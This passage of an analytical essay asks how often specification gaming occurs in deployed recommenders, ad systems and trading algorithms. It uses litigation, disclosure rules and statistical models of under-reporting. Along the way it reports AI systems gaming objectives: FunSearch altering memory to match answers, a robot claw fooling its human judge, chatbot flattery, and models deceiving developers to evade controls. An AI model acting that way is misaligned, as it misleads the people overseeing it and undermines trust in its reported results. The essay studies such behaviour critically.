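The jury didn't have to decide what objective the ranking pursued or whether a different one would have done less harm. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the plaintiffs focused on design, including autoplay and infinite scroll. Their lawyers also chose exhibits to show that executives knew of the danger to children. NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026) reports that when several states took Meta to trial in Oakland in August, its lawyer accused them of cherry-picking. Even if each exhibit is genuine, together they may not be representative of Meta's research.

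Settlements have slowed the release of new exhibits. Meta settled with nearly every state and territory on August 26, days after the Oakland trial began. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) puts the value at up to $18 billion, and *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts it at $17.1 billion. Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. The next Los Angeles trial would have been Snap's first, and its chief executive was due to testify, but Snap settled during jury selection. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials in March 2027.

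New Mexico stayed out of the states' settlement, and in October 2026 a judge there ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users. The case began with the misuse of personal data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but it also covered Meta's handling of hate speech and misinformation. Jurors found 26 of 29 public statements misleading, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026). Meta said it was confident of winning on appeal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Because the penalty was for what Meta had told the public, a cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that saying less is safer.

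### What released code leaves out

Twitter released its 2023 ranking code voluntarily. The documentation listed weights for replies, retweets and likes, as well as a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, −74 for reactions such as blocking or muting the author, and −369 for reporting the post.

The weights multiply probabilities, so a 0.1 percent chance that the user would report a post lowered its score by 0.369, about as much as a 74 percent chance of a like would raise it. Twitter's engineers originally set the weights so that each kind of reaction contributed about equally on average. They later adjusted the weights to improve "platform metrics" that the documentation didn't name, so the objective the weights were tuned for remained private.

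Twitter also withheld the trained network and its training data. Outsiders could see how the score combined the probabilities, but they couldn't calculate the probabilities for a real user or find out whether the network had learned that hostile posts get replies. They had no access to the experiments that led Twitter to these weights.

X's August 2026 release gave replies a lower weight, which could mean either that X had found them to be a bad proxy or that its business priorities had changed. The Facebook leak, by contrast, contains little code but records why staff chose the weights and what they later thought was wrong with them.

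### Reasons for silence

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason to keep a ranking system private, since publishing a formula ends its legal protection as a secret and may help competitors. But this is a better reason to withhold numbers and code than to withhold the fact that the system failed. Google and Bing both explained what had gone wrong without revealing their formulas.

Employees also sign confidentiality agreements. US securities rules bar companies from using these agreements to stop staff from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the routes Haugen used. The rules don't protect an engineer who tells a safety researcher about a ranking system's odd behavior. However, the agreements matter only when the employer objects to publication. Engineers at Bing, Google and Twitter published under their own names, and Linden wrote about Amazon's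 pop-up ads on his blog after leaving.

Fear of liability fits the pattern better. A study that finds harm can become evidence that the company knew about it, as Meta's research did. Most of the failures that companies chose to publish involved annoyance, wasted clicks or too many notifications, which are unlikely to lead to large damages. In 2025, while facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, Meta described such a problem on Instagram but gave no figures. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's flattery is an exception because it concerned possible harm to users, though the behavior was already public.

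Companies also worry about helping spammers, and X gave this reason for its omissions. It is a good reason for hiding a system that detects abuse, but a weaker one for hiding a ranking failure, especially after the company has fixed it. Publishers can often work out what a ranker rewards from their own traffic. Spanish political parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement, which they had learned without seeing the MSI weights. YouTube announced its switch to watch time, partly so that video makers would adapt.

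Career incentives probably matter less than they do in academia. Facebook's data scientists wrote detailed accounts of what had gone wrong with MSI, so they evidently had reason to report failures to colleagues. Publishing outside the company takes extra work and requires permission, and it brings an engineer little credit unless the failure illustrates a useful method, as the failures at Bing and Google did.

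### Rules that require disclosure

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to covering a case like MSI. Since 2023 it has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year, and also before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to public debate, minors and mental well-being, and platforms must consider their recommender and advertising systems when assessing them. Independent auditors check compliance. Platforms must publish their assessments but can remove confidential information. The first reports appeared in November 2024.

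Facebook's findings about political parties would be relevant to such an assessment. But the Act requires platforms to describe risks and remedies, not to report each time a metric rises while user satisfaction falls. A platform could acknowledge that ranking may promote divisive posts without publishing its weights or test results, and it might leave out a notification system that is merely annoying.

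The Act's rules on researcher access could reveal more. Since October 29, 2025, approved researchers have been able to request private data to study systemic risks, and the European Commission's examples of such data include A/B test results. Platforms can ask a regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create security problems. Researchers also have to know which data to ask for, which is difficult if the failure is still secret.

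Enforcement is also uncertain. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors in Oakland were shown a document describing Meta's approach to regulation in general: "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." According to the same passage, the company complies in other cases.

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The high-risk categories include hiring, so the rules could cover a tool like Amazon's, but they don't include social media feeds, ordinary ad auctions or trading. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed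 adding the largest platforms' recommenders, but the final law left them out. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. They wouldn't have to report a chatbot's flattery unless it led to serious harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, has an even higher threshold. It requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. One type resembles gaming in that a model deceives its developer to get around controls. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The broken tool calls at Cursor would fall well below that threshold. The reports are exempt from the state's public records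 law, though the office must publish anonymized summaries from 2027.

Financial regulators have more access to trading programs than the public does. Under EU rules in force since 2018, they can demand descriptions of a firm's algorithmic strategies and trading limits, and high-frequency firms must keep records of their orders. Firms must also report suspected market manipulation. A firm would therefore have to report a program that had learned to spoof, if it recognized the pattern, but not one that lost the firm money by following a bad proxy.

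US brokers that provide market access must maintain risk controls, which their chief executives certify each year. In 2015 the US derivatives regulator proposed giving itself access to trading firms' source code without a subpoena, but it withdrew the plan in 2020 after strong industry objections. Most detailed public accounts of trading failures therefore come from investigations, such as those into Knight Capital and the flash crash, which both began after disruptions that the whole market could see.

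## What the gap implies about how often gaming happens

The near absence of recommenders, advertising systems and trading algorithms from the lists suggests an argument about frequency:

1. The lists contain few cases from these systems.
2. If gaming were common in these systems, the lists would contain many.
3. So gaming is uncommon in these systems.

The lists of specification gaming cases contain few from deployed production systems. This would imply that gaming is rare in those systems if gaming usually ended up on a list, but that assumption is the weak point of the argument.

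*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. It calls specification gaming "a very common phenomenon" and cites the 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues for its numerous examples. But 62 examples could come from a hundred experiments or a hundred thousand. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) reports that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which requires a count of miles as well as deaths. Lists of gaming cases have no comparable total to divide by, because nobody records the systems that people checked and found to be sound. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) makes the same point about language models, warning that published exploits are not estimates of prevalence.

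### A model of the filters

A case reaches a list only if somebody detects it, somebody discloses it, people classify it as gaming, and somebody submits it to a list that accepts it. Each step is a selection filter, where a real case can drop out. If there are $N$ deployed systems and gaming occurs in a share $b$ of them (the base rate), the expected number of listed cases is

$$E = N \times b \times p_{\text{detect}} \times p_{\text{disclose}} \times p_{\text{classify}} \times p_{\text{list}}.$$

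Each $p$ is the chance that a case passes a filter after passing the earlier ones.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 1,000 systems and the four chances are 0.3, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 0.00006, so 6 in every 100,000 cases of gaming would be listed. At a base rate of 50 percent, 500 systems game their objectives and the expected number of listed cases is 0.03. At 5 percent, 50 systems do and the expected number is 0.003, so the list would almost certainly be empty at either rate.

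If listed cases follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare and independent events, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the expected number of listed cases. That chance is 0.970 for the higher base rate and 0.997 for the lower one, so an empty list favors the lower rate by a factor of 1.03. Someone who had given the lower rate a 50 percent probability, with the higher rate as the only alternative, would raise that probability to 50.7 percent.

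If the filters let through 100 times as many cases, the expected numbers of listed cases are 3 and 0.3, and an empty list favors the lower rate by a factor of about 15. The same person should then be 94 percent confident in the lower rate. Scarcity can therefore be evidence that gaming is less common, but only if enough real cases reach the list. With 1,000 systems and a base rate of 50 percent, about 6 in every 1,000 real cases would have to get through for the list to have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one.

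The filters alone can also produce the contrast between research and deployment. Suppose researchers run 10,000 experiments with the same 5 percent base rate, and one in ten of their gaming cases reaches a list because they watch their agents closely and like to share what they find. The list would then have about 50 research cases, compared with 0.003 from deployed systems.

Counting cases beyond the lists still doesn't show how often gaming happens. If the count includes every published case that fits the definition, whatever its publisher called it, the last two filters no longer apply. With the invented figures, the expected count is then 3 at the higher base rate and 0.3 at the lower one. Google's ads, YouTube's recommender and Facebook's feed arguably make three already, and three cases are about 67 times as likely at the higher rate. But if the chance of disclosure is 0.2 instead of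 0.02, the expected count at the lower rate is also 3, so the three cases are no longer evidence for the higher rate.

*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) describes the general problem. If the true number of cases follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, and each case has a probability $\pi$ of being recorded, the recorded number follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\pi\lambda$. We can therefore estimate only the product from the records, because a high rate with poor reporting can produce the same distribution of counts as a low rate with good reporting.

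Stoner and colleagues applied their method to tuberculosis in Brazil, where notification is mandatory and the World Health Organization had estimated that the authorities detected between 84 and 91 percent of cases. Separating $\pi$ from $\lambda$ requires either outside information like this estimate or some places where the count is known to be complete. For gaming in deployed systems, there are good reasons to think that every filter lets few cases through, but nobody has measured one. Stoner and colleagues also found that they couldn't determine from the method alone whether a factor affects the number of cases or the reporting of them. Company size could easily affect both, since large platforms optimize harder and get more attention from journalists.

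High counts are ambiguous in the same way, as *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out. Developers have reported more gaming in language models than in feeds, which could mean either that gaming is more common in language models or that developers report more of it there.

### When counts and rates move in opposite directions

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain of six filters for incident databases: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database and fit with its scope. According to the paper, biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively". Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is likely to pass through the filters, while slow, diffuse harm is not.

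Their main example shows how misleading a count can be, though it isn't about gaming. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users asked for support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, and the estimated number of these failures rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. But the number of conversations in which users sought support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated failure rate fell from 60 to 33 percent. These estimates are rough, because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, but the rate fell substantially if they are even approximately right.

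Filters also differ between companies and change over time. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with corporate disclosures, warns that databases built from media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing trends in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI increases reports, but journalists may lose interest in individual failures as the technology becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. If so, as failures in deployed systems become more common, each one could become less likely to be recorded.

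Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Under that rule, someone who can't rule out any base rate between 0.1 and 50 percent for deployed recommenders would have to abstain.

### The case that gaming really is rarer in deployment

None of this shows that gaming is common in deployed systems, and there are good reasons to expect less of it there than in research.

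Many deployed systems can do very little, which limits the ways they can game their objectives. FunSearch, a research system at Google DeepMind, used a language model to write programs that solve mathematical problems. One of its developers told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found where the computer's memory stored the correct answer and altered that memory to make the answer easier to match. A feed ranker, by contrast, can only put posts in order. It can still favor posts that get clicks and disappoint readers, but it can't tamper with the click counter. Dharna and colleagues observe that the range of possible exploits grows as optimization moves from constrained behavior to whole programs.

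Another reason concerns how systems learn. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, distinguish learning from data, in which a program fits examples that its own behavior can't change, from learning from experience, their term for reinforcement learning. They call a learner strategic if it changes the world while optimizing its reward. They prove that learning from data is not strategic, and argue that most machine learning in use is learning from data. In their account, Netflix's recommender learned what viewers liked from past data, and binge viewing emerged only after its launch. They compare this to the carbon dioxide from car engines, an unintended effect that involves no strategy by the engine.

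The proof is a good reason to doubt that a ranker trained on old logs chooses posts in order to change its users. It is a much weaker reason to think the ranker serves them well, because the clicks in the logs may already be a bad proxy, as they were at YouTube. Many companies also retrain on fresh logs that the previous version of the system helped produce, which puts them somewhere between the two kinds of learning.

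Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn against releasing a product and then letting it learn from live experience. They imagine self-driving cars rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping to the legal speed. One day all the cars stop, and when their passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive away empty at exactly the speed limit. The story is hypothetical, but Cursor has since trained a coding model on live users and reported two real exploits, both much less dramatic.

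Commercial pressure is another reason. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying rather than crash constantly. The essay is about much more capable AI, but the reasoning also applies to an ad system that advertisers can abandon when sales don't follow. It applies less well to a feed, since users may not notice a slow decline or may have nowhere else to go. The essay also raises the concern that flawed systems will be easier to build than sound ones, and that people will deploy them anyway.

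Staff also review and repair deployed systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. But review has limits. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot claw that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so the person judging it thought it had grasped the object. They also argue that retraining a model after each exploit can't reliably prevent the next one.

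#### Scale and vague goals

Two features of large platforms, however, make gaming more likely. The first is that they optimize more. A researcher who trains an agent twenty times will find only exploits that raise the score noticeably. A platform that tests thousands of changes on millions of users can detect and keep a change that raises engagement by a hundredth of a percent, whether the gain comes from better recommendations or from a flaw in the metric.

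The intended objective of a deployed system is often vague. Anyone can see whether a boat has finished a race, but there is no such clear test for "relevance" or "time well spent". A vague goal makes a gap between proxy and intention both more likely and harder to prove. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say they don't know whether binge viewing is good or bad for society. They also imagine a chatbot that is rewarded for making people happy and does so by making them less intelligent, which they think could take a generation to notice.

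#### How testing affects both rarity and detection

It is hard to tell whether gaming is rare in deployed systems or just rarely detected, because testing before launch contributes to both. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes developers holding back systems that are visibly unsafe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says that a misspecified goal can do large-scale harm only if it is subtle enough for people to deploy the system.

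Suppose 100 systems have flawed proxies, and the flaw is conspicuous in 60 of them and subtle in 40. Testing removes 90 percent of the conspicuous flaws and 10 percent of the subtle ones, so 6 and 36 remain. If outsiders detect half of the conspicuous flaws and 2 percent of the subtle ones, they find about 4 cases. Without testing, they would have found about 31. Testing reduces the number of flawed systems by a factor of 2.4 but the number of detected cases by a factor of 8. In this example, gaming is rarer after launch, but not nearly as rare as the public record suggests.

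The claim that gaming is rare is therefore most believable for conspicuous tricks, and for systems with a narrow job and a measurable goal, such as a program that fills a share order at close to the day's average price. It is least believable for small, lasting gaps between what a feed promotes and what its users value.

### What counts as one case

A base rate also depends on what one counts. Suppose ten platforms have 1.2 billion users in total, and only the largest, with 1 billion, has a feed that games its proxy. Then gaming affects 10 percent of feeds but 83 percent of users. If the flaw influences one in 200 of that feed's posts, and all users see the same number of posts, it affects about 0.4 percent of the posts shown across the ten platforms. A safety researcher asking how often optimization goes wrong might want the share of feeds, while a regulator would probably care more about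 the share of users. The filter model counts systems, so it gives this feed no more weight than the product suggestions on a small shop's website.

Incident databases have the same difficulty. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposes grouping similar events as "variants" of one incident, because a single model can produce thousands of incidents that nobody reports. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harmful conversations lay behind the 12 database entries for 2025. Their estimate was between 10,014 and 110,025, mostly because two of the entries summarized large numbers of conversations. The OECD's monitor listed 9,218 incidents when they checked, compared with 1,460 in the AI Incident Database. Some of the difference comes from the monitor's software, which may count two articles about the same event as separate incidents if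 they appear more than four days apart.

A lasting mismatch may not be an event at all. Facebook's points system rewarded angry comments every day for months, and no particular day was the incident. Epidemiologists deal with chronic illness by separating incidence, the rate at which new cases appear, from prevalence, the share of a population affected at a given time. If incidence $I$ and the average duration $D$ of a case are stable, prevalence is

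$$P = \frac{I D}{1 + I D}.$$

Suppose 2 percent of sound feeds develop a mismatch each month. If companies take ten months to fix each one, 17 percent of feeds have a mismatch at any time. If they take one month, the figure is 2 percent. Repairing each mismatch quickly can make gaming rare at any given moment even if new cases keep appearing at the same rate. A list of gaming cases is closer to a record of incidence, since each entry records one discovery, but users experience prevalence.

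Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing every such question in a fixed form that names the subjects, what exposes them to the risk, the countable event and the period. An example would be "Among feeds with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU that changed their ranking in 2026, how many launched a change that raised engagement and lowered surveyed satisfaction?" The answer would leave out many things people might call gaming, but two researchers could agree on it.

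### Ways to estimate a rate

Laboratory tests don't show how often deployed systems game their specifications. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), for instance, models cheated in 20.8 to 76.1 percent of attempts, but on tasks with planted shortcuts. Measuring the rate for deployed systems requires a known set of systems and a way of finding gaming that doesn't depend on somebody deciding to publish it. The figures in the examples below are again invented.

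#### Random audits

Auditors could pick systems at random from a full register of one kind and check each against a fixed definition of gaming. If they examine 60 and find no gaming, the base rate is probably below 5 percent, using the rule of thumb of 3 divided by the number examined. If their method catches only half of the real cases, the limit rises to 10 percent. Either result would be far more informative than an empty list of documented cases, which can be empty because nobody looked.

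This assumes that the register is complete, that the auditors get enough access, and that companies can't refuse. Suppose the lottery picks 100 systems, 40 owners refuse, and auditors find gaming in 12 of the other 60. The rate among all 100 could then be anywhere from 12 percent, if none of the 40 games its objective, to 52 percent, if all of them do. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to incident databases, where the range widens as more incidents go unreported. It describes partnerships with the companies that run the systems as the most direct route to the missing denominators. It also recommends logging near misses, as aviation does through a confidential reporting system. For a feed, a near miss might be a change that a team rejected because it raised clicks but lowered satisfaction.

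#### Metric reviews registered in advance

Before each test, a company could write down what it wants to achieve, how it will measure that separately from the proxy, and how large a decline would count as a failure. It would then report every result, which would give a rate of gaming per launch instead of per system. Writing down the criteria in advance would stop the company from redefining its goal after seeing the data.

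The raw count would still need correcting. Suppose 400 launches raise engagement and 20 of them show a statistically significant fall in satisfaction. If the test gives a false alarm for 2.5 percent of harmless launches and detects only 20 percent of harmful ones, the estimated number of harmful launches is

$$\frac{20 - 0.025 \times 400}{0.20 - 0.025} \approx 57,$$

or about 14 percent. The correction assumes that the company knows how sensitive its test is. The whole design also assumes that surveyed satisfaction tracks the intended objective, that slow harm appears before the test ends, and that the company doesn't leave out embarrassing launches.

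#### Overlap between catalogues

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for lists. If one catalogue has $n_1$ cases, another has $n_2$, and $m$ cases are in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{T} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Krakovna's list has 62 cases and the collection by Dharna and colleagues has 26, with 6 in both, which gives a capture-recapture estimate of about 269 cases in total. This estimate is unreliable because the method assumes that the catalogues are independent and that every case is equally easy to find, but Krakovna worked on both, and both favor amusing stories. Shared sources inflate the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor also draw on many of the same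 sources. Some of the 26 anecdotes aren't about gaming, which pushes the estimate up.

Neither collection has any cases from recommenders, advertising systems or trading algorithms, so for these the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Overlap between two catalogues can't reveal a population that both miss entirely. It might be better to compile one catalogue from companies' engineering papers and another from regulators' files, using the same definition for both. Even then, the result would be a number of cases, and getting a rate would still require dividing it by the number of systems.

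#### Repeat reports

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses repeat reports of the same problem to estimate how readily residents report local problems. The first report shows that the problem exists, and the frequency of later ones gives the reporting rate. If known faults in feeds receive an average of 2 further reports a year, a similar fault has a 14 percent chance ($e^{-2}$) of going unreported for a year. At 0.1 reports a year, the chance is 90 percent.

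The method needs only public reports, but it assumes that they arrive independently and at a steady rate. Once a newspaper has described a fault, other people start looking for it, so later reports come faster. The method would then underestimate how common unreported faults are. It also assumes that unreported faults resemble reported ones, which is doubtful if the unreported ones are mostly slow and subtle.

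#### A complete count inside one company

A full review of one company's experiments could measure some of the filters, much as complete records from a few places would help Stoner and colleagues separate the number of tuberculosis cases from the share that gets reported. If reviewers found 50 cases of gaming, of which staff had noticed 15 and the company had published 1, the chance of detection would be 0.3 and the chance of disclosure after detection about 0.07. Applying those figures to other companies would be risky, because a company that lets reviewers in is probably more open than most. Leaked archives don't require the company's consent, but the person leaking them chooses what to copy.
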